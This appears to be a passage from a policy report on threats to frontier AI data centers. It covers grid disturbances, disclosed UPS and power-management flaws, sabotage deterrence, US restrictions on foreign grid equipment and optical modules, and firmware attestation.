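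Binding rules are coming. In July 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file its first standards for these sites by December 31. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November. The first NERC standards won't set minimum ride-through requirements, which specify how severe a disturbance a site must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

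PJM's own proposal would take effect sooner, on January 16, 2027. It would require sites of 50 MW or more to ride through ordinary faults and give existing sites a year to comply, according to PJM (2026). Texas has had such rules since August 2026. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of these sites and expects up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers in the July event were "disconnecting too early," PJM reports.

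Staying connected lets more of a disturbance reach the data center's equipment. Savalia writes that some sites need only new settings, but others run firmware that the vendor never designed for such adjustments, or need design changes that take years. In simulations, *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) found that battery storage inside data centers could reduce the swings in voltage and frequency that AI workloads cause. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) proposes that grid equipment account for how long a voltage problem lasts as well as its size, so that fewer sites disconnect unnecessarily.

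It is hard to know how well any of these measures will work. Cheerla and Yogarathnam reviewed 160 documents and found no model of a specific data center that had correctly predicted how the site responded to a real disturbance that wasn't used to build the model. None of the grid operators' procedures they examined required testing a model this way against a fixed standard. A site could therefore pass a grid operator's review and still disconnect from the grid during the next fault.

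### Flaws in networked power equipment

A grid fault can only push a site onto its backup, but someone who controls the UPS may be able to switch off its output, which would cut power to the servers even while the grid is working. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers switched off UPSs that supported the power companies' own computers.

In March 2022 the security company Armis disclosed three flaws, which it named TLStorm, in APC Smart-UPS units made by Schneider Electric. Two of them let an attacker take over some models remotely without a password. The third let an attacker install altered firmware because the units did not check updates properly. In a laboratory, Armis's researchers damaged a unit remotely until it gave off smoke. Schneider Electric released fixes and advice for customers who couldn't install them immediately.

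Later that month, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of Energy warned that attackers were getting into internet-connected UPS devices, often because owners had kept the factory usernames and passwords. The agencies didn't name any victims or say what the attackers had done. They told owners to take the devices' management pages off the internet if possible, and otherwise to protect them with a secure connection, strong passwords and multi-factor authentication. The warning is better evidence of a real threat than the Armis demonstration, though it did not link the break-ins to TLStorm.

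In August 2023, the security company Trellix reported four flaws in CyberPower's PowerPanel Enterprise, software for managing power equipment across a data center, and five in Dataprobe's iBoot power-distribution unit, which divides power among devices and can switch them on and off remotely. An attacker could bypass the login on either product and cut power to connected equipment, or use the product as a way into the rest of the network. Both manufacturers released fixes, and Trellix knew of no attacks that had used the flaws.

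In May 2025, CISA published two critical flaws in Vertiv communication equipment for monitoring power and cooling systems. One let an attacker bypass the login, and the other could let an attacker run their own code. In July, several flaws in Schneider Electric's Data Center Expert monitoring software became public. The most serious could let an outsider take over the server running the software without a password, but only if the owner had turned on a type of web access that is off by default. Both companies fixed the flaws in new versions of their products.

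| Year | Product | Possible effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | APC Smart-UPS | Take over the UPS, cut power or damage the unit | New firmware and restricted network access |
| 2023 | CyberPower PowerPanel Enterprise | Control connected power equipment | New software version |
| 2023 | Dataprobe iBoot | Switch off connected devices | New firmware |
| 2025 | Vertiv monitoring equipment | Bypass the login or run code on the device | New firmware |
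| 2025 | Schneider Electric Data Center Expert | Take over the monitoring server | New software version |

Some of these findings apply to frontier sites more than others. A Smart-UPS typically protects a server room or a few racks, and the iBoot is also small equipment. A frontier campus uses much larger UPSs, which may run different firmware and be on better-protected networks. Vertiv, however, is a major supplier to large data centers. Monitoring software is an attractive target at a site of any size because one server may be connected to hundreds of devices. An intruder on that server could switch the devices off only if the software can send commands as well as receive readings. An operator that needs only the readings can block the commands.

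Large sites also divide their load among many UPSs, so an attacker who took over one would usually stop only part of the cluster. That may still interrupt a training run, because the chips work in lockstep. But the operator could restart the run on the remaining servers, and staff can often bypass a failed UPS by hand and power the servers directly from the grid or the generators.

### When the backup causes the failure

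On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving UPS batteries. It burned for about 22 hours. The government at first reported that 647 computer systems had stopped, including those for postal, identity and emergency services, and later raised the total to 709. Two weeks after the fire, staff had restored only about 30 percent of the systems.

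The fire also destroyed a storage service for civil servants that held 858 terabytes and had no copy at another site. A frontier developer could lose its checkpoints the same way if it kept every copy in one building. A copy at another site prevents this, but thieves could target that copy too, so it needs the same protection as the original.

A much smaller failure at Google shows how a UPS can turn a brief problem into a long one. On March 29, 2025, part of Google's cloud region in Columbus, Ohio, lost grid power, and the UPS batteries failed when they should have supplied power until the generators took over. Customers had problems for about six hours. Engineers restored power by bypassing the UPS and connecting the generators directly.

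Both cases were accidents at sites that do ordinary computing, but they are better guides to recovery than a laboratory demonstration because they include delays from smoke, cooling, damaged equipment and the order in which staff have to restart systems. In Daejeon, the batteries were close enough to the servers that a battery fire could destroy the servers. The main protection is distance and fire-resistant walls, which work equally well whether the fire starts through carelessness or sabotage.

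### What one interruption costs

A loss of power is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work, and the restart time comes on top:

Average loss = (checkpoint interval ÷ 2) + restart time

With a checkpoint every 30 minutes and a one-hour restart, an interruption would lose an average of 15 minutes of work plus 60 minutes of restart time, or 75 minutes in total. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, at an assumed cost of $3 per chip per hour, the lost time would be worth $375,000, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier model. Delaying a run by 30 days would take about 576 such interruptions.

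Restart time accounts for 60 of the 75 minutes, so saving checkpoints twice as often would reduce the loss by only 7.5 minutes, while restarting twice as fast would reduce it by 30. Restarting may take longer than an hour after a complete loss of power, because staff may have to restart the cooling first and replace parts that fail when the power returns.

The formula leaves out the length of the outage itself, which has to be added if the site can't run on backup power. The table compares several cases with a 54-day run, the period covered by Meta's Llama 3 record. It assumes the whole run stops each time and can't move to another site.

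| Event | Time lost | Compared with a 54-day run |
|---|---|---|
| One momentary loss of power | 75 minutes | 0.1% |
| A momentary loss of power every day | 67.5 hours in total | 5% |
| One six-hour outage without backup | 7.25 hours | 0.6% |
| A 27-day repair | About 27 days | 50% |
| Waiting 128 weeks for a transformer | About 896 days | Nearly 17 times as long |

The 128 weeks is the average wait for large power transformers in the second quarter of 2025, according to the energy research company Wood Mackenzie. The last row is a worst case, because a large campus normally has several transformers and losing one might leave most of the site running. An operator with a spare could replace the lost transformer in days or weeks. Some operators could also generate their own power on site or move the run to another campus.

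The 27-day repair time comes from the April 2013 attack on the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, in which gunmen damaged 17 transformers. The utility routed power around the substation and avoided a major blackout. Repairing a damaged transformer can be far quicker than waiting for a new one. Buying a spare that fits the site is probably the most useful precaution against the longest outages, and it works whatever caused the damage.

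An attacker working through software would therefore have to damage equipment that is hard to replace, or interrupt the run repeatedly, to cause a serious delay. Repeated interruptions would give staff more chances to find the cause. Lasting damage is difficult because transformers and generators usually have protective devices that disconnect them in dangerous conditions. In 2007, researchers at Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a diesel generator by remote command in a government test called Aurora. The test is good evidence that software can break heavy machinery, but the researchers had full knowledge of the machine, and the industry has since had nearly two decades to add protection against that method.

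### Drone strikes on Amazon data centers

On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli strikes on Iran, drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from putting out fires. It expected a long recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

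Amazon divides each cloud region into separate groups of data centers so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others. The strikes disrupted two of the three groups in the Emirates at the same time. Separating sites by a few miles protects well against a fire or a failed transformer, but much less well against an enemy that can choose several targets.

These data centers served ordinary cloud customers, and nobody has reported that the strikes interrupted frontier model training. The strikes still did more lasting damage to data centers than any publicly known cyberattack on power equipment. The attackers didn't have to understand the UPS settings or find a firmware flaw, but they needed weapons within range and a government willing to accept the consequences. Outside a major war, those requirements make such an attack much less likely against a site in Tennessee or Texas.

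A cyberattack would be easier to deny than a physical attack and might cause no deaths, so a government could be willing to use one in peacetime, even for a brief disruption. An attacker could also combine the two by physically cutting a site's grid connection and then hacking the generators and controls on which the site would entirely depend.

### Would states sabotage rivals' AI projects?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country with AI far more capable than humans could dominate the others, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI. The paper argues that rivals would therefore have strong reasons to stop such a project before it succeeded, and would probably be able to, since large data centers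 are hard to hide and defend. It concludes that each government, knowing this, would hesitate to make an all-out attempt to build such AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the term "mutual assured AI malfunction," or MAIM, for a standoff in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. The name comes from the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The possible measures escalate from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, and finally to physical strikes. The paper recommends building large data centers away from cities to limit civilian deaths in a strike, but the largest current site on Epoch AI's list is in Memphis.

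*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the AI security advisory company Gladstone AI, warned more specifically that relatively cheap attacks could disable leading US sites for months. It based this conclusion on interviews with data center engineers and people with intelligence and special forces experience. It also warned that many critical components come from China, which could delay replacements during a crisis. Gladstone left out the details of the attacks for safety reasons, which was responsible but means outsiders can't check the claim about their cost. The claim about months of downtime is more plausible, since the wait for a transformer alone can exceed two years.

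Critics of MAIM doubt that it would deter anyone. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argues that governments would struggle to tell when a rival was close to a decisive breakthrough, particularly if it came from a better algorithm instead of a larger data center, so they might attack on a false alarm or wait too long. Researchers at RAND have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons and warned that strikes on another nuclear power's AI sites could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence is still the best option.

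The evidence from power equipment supports only part of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's MAIM argument. States have sabotaged industrial equipment at Natanz and power systems in Ukraine, so it would be unwise to assume that they would spare AI sites. But the argument also requires sabotage to be reliable enough that a government would give up a project it considered vital. A brief outage would set a developer back only about 75 minutes, and a developer with several campuses and copies of its checkpoints could continue after losing one site. Destroying enough equipment to stop the developer for months would be harder to do secretly and more likely to bring retaliation.

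Sabotage might still matter in a close race, where a delay of a few weeks could decide who finished first. It would also be more effective against a developer with most of its computing capacity on one campus and no spare transformers. No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a rival's frontier AI project, and no public investigation has found that one did.

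## How are governments restricting foreign equipment?

In the summer of 2026 the US government barred new models of foreign-made grid inverters and gave the Energy Department power to block grid equipment linked to China and some other countries. It also drafted a ban on new Chinese optical modules, but had not issued it by early December. These measures mostly cover the equipment that connects a data center to the grid and omit most of what is inside the building. Country of origin is a poor guide to whether a product has exploitable flaws. It is a better guide to which government could pressure the manufacturer, and better still to whether replacements would keep arriving in a crisis.

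### Inverters on the Covered List

Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and the FCC can't authorize new models of equipment on its Covered List. The list used to cover mainly equipment from named companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025, the FCC has also added entire categories of foreign-made products, starting with drones and then consumer routers.

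The FCC added foreign-made inverters to its Covered List on July 28, 2026, after a group of security agencies convened by the White House judged them an unacceptable risk. The entry applied "regardless of the nationality of the producer," according to the decision quoted by the FCC (2026), so German inverters were treated the same as Chinese ones. Inverters assembled in the United States may also be covered, because American parts generally have to make up more than 65 percent of the cost of components, according to a law firm's guide, Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026).

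The agencies cited dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk of remote access. They warned that manufacturers, particularly in China, might be able to switch off solar plants or push extra power into the grid, which could damage equipment and possibly cause an outage. They also noted that US-based companies supplied only 7 percent of US inverter shipments in 2020, according to projectfinance.law's *Foreign Inverter Ban*.

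A manufacturer can ask the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) or the Department of Homeland Security for an exemption. It must disclose its owners, parts and software, and submit a plan, with dates, for manufacturing in the United States. *It Happened* (2026), by the law firm Stoel Rives, concludes that exemption depends on this manufacturing commitment "rather than on security." The software disclosures have some security value, but a secure inverter from a company with no plans for an American factory would have trouble qualifying, so the rule looks at least as much like industrial policy as protection against sabotage.

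Models that the FCC had already authorized can stay on sale and in use. The commission also waived a restriction on software updates for them until at least January 2029. Without the waiver, the listing could have prevented manufacturers from fixing security flaws in inverters that Americans already owned.

On August 20 the FCC narrowed the entry to inverters that work alongside the public grid, can send power to it and can communicate remotely by radio or cable. It also exempted models that qualify for a tax credit for American manufacturing. The Department of War reasoned that inverters with no grid connection pose risks "limited to local impacts," according to the FCC's revised notice (2026).

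That is sensible if the aim is to protect the public grid. A data center operator has different priorities, because a UPS failure can stop a training run even if nobody outside the campus notices. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, thinks ordinary UPSs and similar equipment inside data centers are now less likely to fall under the entry. A UPS designed to sell battery power back to the grid might still be covered.

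### The executive order on grid equipment

President Trump signed a broader measure on August 26. Its official number in the Federal Register is Executive Order 14421, but several law firms, including Davis Wright Tremaine and, at first, McGuireWoods, used 14420. A search for one number can therefore miss commentary that uses the other.

The text, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), restricts buying, importing, transferring or installing foreign-made grid equipment. It doesn't ban everything foreign. The prohibition applies only when all of these conditions are met:

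- A foreign country or citizen has an interest in the deal, which began after August 26, 2026.
- The energy secretary has determined that the equipment, or an important component, program or service connected with it, comes from a supplier under the ownership, control or jurisdiction of a "Covered Foreign Entity."
- The secretary has also determined that the deal poses an undue risk, for example of sabotage, unauthorized access or a cut in supplies.

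Covered Foreign Entities include countries under a US arms embargo. There are 24 of these, and China is by far the most important for this equipment, according to *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback* (Bonner, 2026). McGuireWoods's list includes Russia, Iran and North Korea, but also Cyprus, a member of the European Union, so an arms embargo is a rough measure of who might sabotage an electricity grid. The energy secretary can add other countries and companies.

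The order also applies to equipment already in use. After making the necessary findings, the secretary can require owners to isolate, monitor, replace or remove it. The secretary must first consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available. The secretary can also approve trusted suppliers in advance, or allow a deal on condition that the buyer reduces the risk.

Much of this comes from an order Trump signed in May 2020, about the time the public learned of the Chinese transformer diverted to Sandia. Biden suspended that order for 90 days in January 2021, and the Energy Department later revoked the only ban it had issued under the order, which covered equipment serving critical defense sites. McGuireWoods' *Executive Order Expands Scrutiny of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment* (2026) identifies the power over installed equipment as an important addition. The earlier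 reversal also shows a risk for buyers, since a transformer lasts for decades and the rules on where to buy one changed within a year.

### What the order leaves out of a data center

The order covers the "bulk-power system," meaning the high-voltage transmission network and the power stations needed to keep the grid reliable. It includes transmission lines of 69,000 volts or more but excludes local distribution equipment.

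The listed equipment includes substation transformers, circuit breakers, protective relays, turbines, backup generators, grid-connected inverters, battery storage and "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure." The definition begins with items used in the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms and generating stations. A server hall is none of these, so a data center's UPS may not be covered, even though the last item on the list seems to describe it.

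The text better supports the narrower reading, under which the order covers a UPS in a grid control room but not one that serves AI chips. McGuireWoods likewise concludes that the order doesn't regulate all electrical equipment inside a data center, though it may cover some UPSs if they are part of the bulk-power system. The table applies the narrower reading to the parts of an AI campus. Only the Energy Department's rules can settle the uncertain cases.

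| Equipment | Executive order | Revised inverter entry on the Covered List |
|---|---|---|
| Substation connected at 69 kV or more | Probably, if it is part of the transmission network | No |
| On-site turbines and large batteries | Only if the grid relies on them | Only inverters that can feed the grid |
| UPSs and generators for the servers | Unclear, probably not | Only a UPS that can feed the grid |
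| Rack power supplies and voltage regulators | No | No |
| Building and cooling controls | Probably not | No |
| Switches, network cards, optical modules and management controllers | No | No |

Nearly all the parts that could expose model weights or alter a training run are in the last row. Other Covered List entries apply to some network equipment, including Huawei's and ZTE's, but a large AI developer in the United States is unlikely to buy from either.

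The boundary is also odd as a way to protect the grid. The order cites the growth of data centers and AI as a reason an attack on the grid would now do more harm, but the July 2026 event in Virginia showed that data centers' own backup equipment can disturb the grid. A foreign-made UPS could face restrictions in a small substation but not on a 1,000 MW campus, where a hidden fault in hundreds of identical units could affect the grid far more.

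The order's definition of foreign equipment may leave another gap. It covers only equipment that nobody "manufactured, produced, or assembled" in the United States. Read literally, a battery system assembled in Texas from Chinese cells and a Chinese controller would not be foreign. The order lists firmware and remote access as concerns, so the department may well close this gap.

### The rules are still missing

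The Energy Department has until December 24, 2026, to publish rules putting the order into effect, but there was no sign of them by early December. The department asked for advice on September 9. According to the consulting company Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI* (2026), the department's questions included which facts owners record about their equipment, such as the country of manufacture, the firmware version and how it can be accessed remotely, and which facts are usually missing. The department also asked about alternatives to removing equipment, including separating a device from other networks, replacing its firmware or keeping spares.

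These questions matter because a regulator can't order companies to isolate equipment they don't know they have. They also show how much the department still had to decide two weeks after the order. Bonner reports that the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright told clients the result could range from a list of approved suppliers to orders to remove installed equipment.

Buyers can't easily wait, but buying now is risky because the order doesn't define when a deal has been "initiated" and it overrides existing contracts. A developer that ordered a large transformer at the beginning of September 2026 would receive it in February 2029, given the average wait of 128 weeks. If the department decided in the meantime that the supplier was too risky, the developer might have to start again at the end of the queue. Canary Media's *Trump emergency order casts uncertainty over grid battery growth* warns of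 a similar risk to gigawatts of planned battery projects.

The industry broadly supports protecting the grid but dislikes restrictions based on where equipment comes from. The people Bonner interviewed wanted rules based on technical risk, and many companies asked the department to build on NERC's existing security standards instead of writing new ones. Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reports the same complaint, that the order should be based on what equipment does and can do. Walton (2026), in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*, reports that manufacturers also pointed out that the origin of software is often hard to determine. For example, a relay might be made in Switzerland and run code written in India that includes free software from all over the world.

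These companies would save money under looser rules, but their point about software is sound whoever makes it.

### The proposed ban on Chinese optical modules

According to the August Reuters report, officials hoped to issue the ban on new Chinese optical modules before the end of 2026, but industry resisted the plan.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 4 | Reuters reports that the FCC is drafting the ban |
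| August 13 | The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, asks the FCC not to list optical modules |
| September | The FCC completes stricter rules for authorizing equipment, without including optical modules |
| September | Members of Congress from both parties propose keeping Chinese modules out of sensitive government systems |
| October | Morgan Stanley tells clients that the ban may cover only modules that carry 3.2 terabits per second |
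| November 11 | Reuters reports that Microsoft and others have lobbied the White House against a ban |

Kwon (2026) reported in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*, for a South Korean news site, that the September omission relieved the industry. But the FCC could still add modules to the Covered List separately.

The administration's strongest argument for acting before Chinese parts are embedded in American AI infrastructure is that removing them later is slow and expensive. Supporters in Congress go further. The House committee on China pointed out that the Pentagon lists Zhongji Innolight, the largest maker of these modules, as a Chinese military company, and said that such a company "should not be wiring America's data centres."

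Microsoft, like ITI, objects to a ban because of its effect on supply. Microsoft has 35 data centers under construction in the United States and 134 more planned, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026), which carried the November Reuters report. It was one of a few companies that met White House officials to explain how hard it is to find other suppliers. ITI's John Miller said a ban might nearly halt construction and leave companies without the modules they need to connect AI chips they had already bought. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Counterpoint, a market research firm, also expects higher costs and less use of expensive chips.

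Miller has an interest in making the danger sound large, but the cost of idle chips is easy to estimate. At $3 per chip per hour, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 30 days would waste $216 million. A poorly timed ban could interrupt AI work more than most of the attacks it is meant to prevent.

China's embassy in Washington accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies, and had earlier promised to respond to any measure that caused material harm. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) describes retaliation as a serious threat because China controls rare-earth materials and some small components that American laser makers need. It also notes that the administration exempted Chinese optical modules from tariffs in 2025 and later shelved other restrictions on Chinese data center equipment after a trade truce. That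 history suggests officials weigh the security risk against trade, and that the decision may depend on negotiations that have little to do with firmware security.

Two of Reuters' sources confirmed that officials were considering the 3.2-terabit limit, which looks like a compromise along those lines. Manufacturers aren't expected to produce such modules in quantity until 2028, and data centers would start installing them widely in 2029, so American suppliers would have time to expand. But a module's speed has little to do with whether its maker can be trusted. If Chinese firmware is dangerous in a 3.2-terabit module, it is also dangerous in an 800-gigabit one, and data centers could keep buying millions of the slower modules.

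### What counts as Chinese?

Officials have to decide whether to restrict equipment based on where it is made or on who owns or controls the company behind it. The inverter entry is based on place of manufacture, and the executive order is based mainly on ownership and control. Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) describes both as part of a wider trend toward judging products by their origin and by who controls the supplier, not only by their characteristics.

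A rule based on where an optical module is made can give the opposite result from a rule based on which company makes it. Innolight is adding factories in Southeast Asia and sells outside China under the name TeraHop. Cignal AI gives the hypothetical example of a TeraHop module built in Malaysia with an American signal processor and American optics. A rule based on the factory would allow it, but a rule based on the company would ban it. Coherent is an American company with some factories in China, so the results would be reversed for a module it made there.

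Ownership is the better test if a government fears that Beijing could order a company to slip malicious code into an update, because Innolight's engineers could write the same firmware for a module from any factory. The factory matters more if the fear is that someone could alter units on the production line. In August it was unclear what counted as "Chinese" or "new", as the market research firm TrendForce pointed out in a note published by I-Connect007, and a small revision to an existing module could count as a new model.

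### How dependent are data centers on Chinese suppliers?

Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical modules in 2025, Kwon reports, citing Counterpoint. Cignal AI puts their share of data center market revenue at roughly 60 percent. Innolight had $2.6 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 34 percent of a $7.7 billion market. The largest American cloud companies account for more than 60 percent of Innolight's business. Applied Optoelectronics, an American competitor, had $81 million in revenue, about 3 percent as much.

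American companies are strong in the lasers and signal processors that go inside modules, but they lack the capacity to assemble and test the finished modules. Cignal AI expects that contract manufacturers would need years to replace the three Chinese suppliers most exposed to a ban. If companies outside China have 40 percent of the market, they would have to grow to 2.5 times their current size to supply all of it. If worldwide sales doubled again, as they did in the year to early 2026, those companies would have to grow to five times their current size. A US ban would require less growth, since Chinese companies could keep supplying other countries and non-Chinese companies could send more of their output to American buyers.

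The United States also relies heavily on imported transformers, though China is not the main supplier. Wood Mackenzie estimated in August 2025 that imports would provide about 80 percent of the country's supply of large power transformers that year. Those imports come from many countries, including Mexico and South Korea. By contrast, the International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of the batteries sold worldwide came from China.

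| Equipment | Dependence | Date | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical modules | Chinese companies had about two-thirds of world shipments | 2025 | Years, according to Cignal AI |
| Batteries | China made more than three-quarters of those sold worldwide | 2025 report | Probably years, since it requires new factories |
| Large power transformers | Imports from all countries met about 80% of US supply | 2025 estimate | 128 weeks on average for a new order |
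| Inverters | US-based companies had 7% of US shipments | 2020 | No comparable estimate |

The figures measure different things, so the rows can't be ranked. The inverter figure is also old and counts American companies rather than American factories.

### Europe has mostly taken other routes

Lithuania's approach differs most from Washington's. In November 2024 its parliament voted to block Chinese suppliers' remote access to solar, wind and battery plants larger than 100 kW. The law applied to new plants from May 2025 and gave existing ones another year. Owners can still buy Chinese inverters, but they can't let the manufacturers control them from abroad.

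This directly addresses the remote access that manufacturers build into their inverters, and it is much cheaper than replacing the equipment. It would not stop a harmful function that needed no outside command, and it depends on owners enforcing the separation. The Energy Department has asked about alternatives to removal, so it may be considering similar measures. The equivalent for data centers would be to let a foreign supplier sell a UPS but not log in to it.

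The European Union has relied mainly on advice to its members. In 2020 it recommended that governments limit "high-risk" suppliers in 5G mobile networks, and they followed this advice unevenly. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that could make such restrictions binding and extend them to 18 critical sectors, including energy and digital infrastructure. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers connected products regardless of where they are made. It requires anyone who sells them in the EU to design them securely and fix their flaws, with most duties due to apply from December 2027.

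In 2020 the United Kingdom told mobile operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It estimated that its decisions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion, which supports the American argument for restricting equipment before it is installed. The British government classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but for them it has so far preferred general security duties to restrictions on named companies. A bill it introduced in November 2025 would regulate larger data centers and let regulators designate suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services, wherever those suppliers are based.

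### Does country of origin predict compromise?

Most of the equipment in the confirmed break-ins was Western. Cisco, Juniper, F5 and AMI are all American companies. Hackers used Cisco and Juniper routers for spying, state hackers stole F5's source code, and AMI's controller firmware had the MegaRAC flaw. None of these attackers needed Chinese equipment, so a ban on it would not have stopped them.

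This doesn't show that Chinese products are safer. American networks contain mostly Western equipment, so most of the flaws that hackers exploit there will be in Western equipment too. What matters is the rate. Suppose that 90 percent of the switches in a country are Western and 10 percent are Chinese, and that 80 percent of the break-ins happen through Western switches. The Western switches account for most of the break-ins, but the rate for each type is:

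Western: 80 ÷ 90 = 0.89
Chinese: 20 ÷ 10 = 2

In this invented example, a Chinese switch is 2.25 times as likely to be involved. Nobody seems to have published the real numbers for the equipment at AI sites. They would be hard to interpret because attackers choose products that their targets use, and researchers find more flaws in products they study more.

There are too few cases of deliberate tampering for statistics. ZBT's routers came from a Chinese manufacturer, but the routers that the NSA altered were American and the exploding pagers carried a Taiwanese brand. Buyers of the American routers and the pagers could not have learned from the country on the label who had tampered with them. The Energy Department inspected inverters and found no clear case of tampering.

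The better argument for considering where equipment comes from is that governments have legal power over its manufacturers. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work, and rules from 2021 require manufacturers to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days. A Chinese company that can update thousands of devices might therefore receive an order it couldn't refuse, even if it had always behaved honestly. Inspecting the current firmware can't rule that out. Other governments can also pressure companies, but an American AI developer has more reason to worry about a rival state than about its own.

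This argument only applies where the manufacturer keeps some control after the sale. It is strong for an inverter that reports to its maker's servers and weak for a transformer tank or a length of fiber. For an optical module, it depends on who installs the updates. If the data center's own staff test each version and load it through a switch, a malicious update ordered by Beijing would have to get past their tests. A rule that considered both origin and remote access would cover the worrying cases and exclude many harmless ones. The revised inverter entry considers remote access but applies to every foreign country, so it treats a company in an allied democracy the same as one that must follow Beijing's orders.

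The country of origin is most useful for judging the risk that supplies will be disrupted. A government doesn't need a hidden function to stop exports, and China has already restricted sales of rare-earth materials during trade disputes. Both American measures from the summer list supply cuts among the dangers. Data center operators face this risk even if no foreign part contains a hidden function, because failed modules and batteries need regular replacement. But import restrictions also reduce supply, and they do so immediately, while new factories take years to build. An operator can protect itself sooner by keeping more spares and qualifying a second supplier in another country.

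## Which protections exist, and how far do they go?

Operators can now check cryptographically which firmware many server processors, AI chips and network cards are running. They usually can't do the same for optical modules, power supplies, UPS units or cooling controls. In 2024 RAND considered the highest of its security levels unattainable. Researchers have since published a draft standard for that level and a design for one type of site, but no developer has publicly shown that it meets the level. Nearly all the detailed security standards are voluntary for private AI sites in the United States.

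### How attestation works

A compromised device can report a false version number. Attestation replaces that report with evidence that is much harder to forge, in four steps:

1. The chip starts from a root of trust, a small protected block containing startup code that no update can change and a secret key unique to that chip.
2. Before running the first layer of firmware, the startup code measures it by calculating a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the firmware changes. That layer then measures the next one, and so on.
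3. A checking computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and its measurements with a secret key. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old, clean report.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. If they match, it can let the device join the network or give it the key to the model weights.

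Many chips combine the measurements into a single running record, *R*. With *H* for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, each new layer updates the record like this:

*R*new = *H*(*R*old ‖ *H*(firmware))

Until the chip restarts, it allows no other change to the record. The previous layer records malicious firmware before that firmware runs, and the firmware can't compute an entry that would return the record to the expected value.

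In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) count firmware attacks among the most significant threats to AI data centers. They consider a root of trust effective against attacks on a server's startup firmware.

Attestation identifies the firmware a device is running but doesn't show whether that firmware is safe. A server with the MegaRAC flaw could have passed, because it was running AMI's genuine firmware. An official release in which the manufacturer had put malicious code would pass too. Attestation also doesn't detect an intruder who breaks in after startup without changing the firmware, or an added radio that the chip never measures. *TEE.fail* showed that someone with physical access can steal the keys that sign attestation reports.

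The list of known good values also takes work to maintain. A site with 12,500 servers that checks 20 pieces of firmware in each has 250,000 values to compare. If one in a thousand differs because of a missed update, staff have to investigate 250 mismatches to rule out an intruder.

### Which parts support it?

| Part | Can it attest to its firmware? |
|---|---|
| Server processors | Yes, on current Intel and AMD server models |
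| AI chips | Yes, on Nvidia's data center chips since the H100; others vary |
| Management controllers | On many newer servers, often through a separate security chip |
| Network cards | On recent high-end models |
| Switches | On some models, though usually not for the modules plugged into them |
| Optical modules | Rarely |
| Power supplies and voltage regulators | Rarely |
| UPS units and generator controllers | Rarely |
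| Building and cooling controls | Rarely |

For the devices in the last four rows, the owner can typically read a serial number and a firmware version, but the device reports both. Signed updates don't let the owner confirm a year later what the device is running.

Even the best AI chips have gaps in their protection. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. An attacker who defeats that processor's protection could also weaken the AI chip's. Manufacturers also generally exclude physical attacks from the threats they promise to protect against.

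### Open designs and outside reviews

Manufacturers have traditionally kept the design of their roots of trust secret, so customers couldn't check how good they were. The Open Compute Project, through which large data center companies share hardware designs, now offers an open design called Caliptra. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it as a block that manufacturers can build into processors, AI chips and other devices. Anyone can look for flaws in the design, and NCC Group, a security company, has reviewed its firmware from the permanent startup code upward. Neither the open design nor the review proves that a finished chip matches the design.

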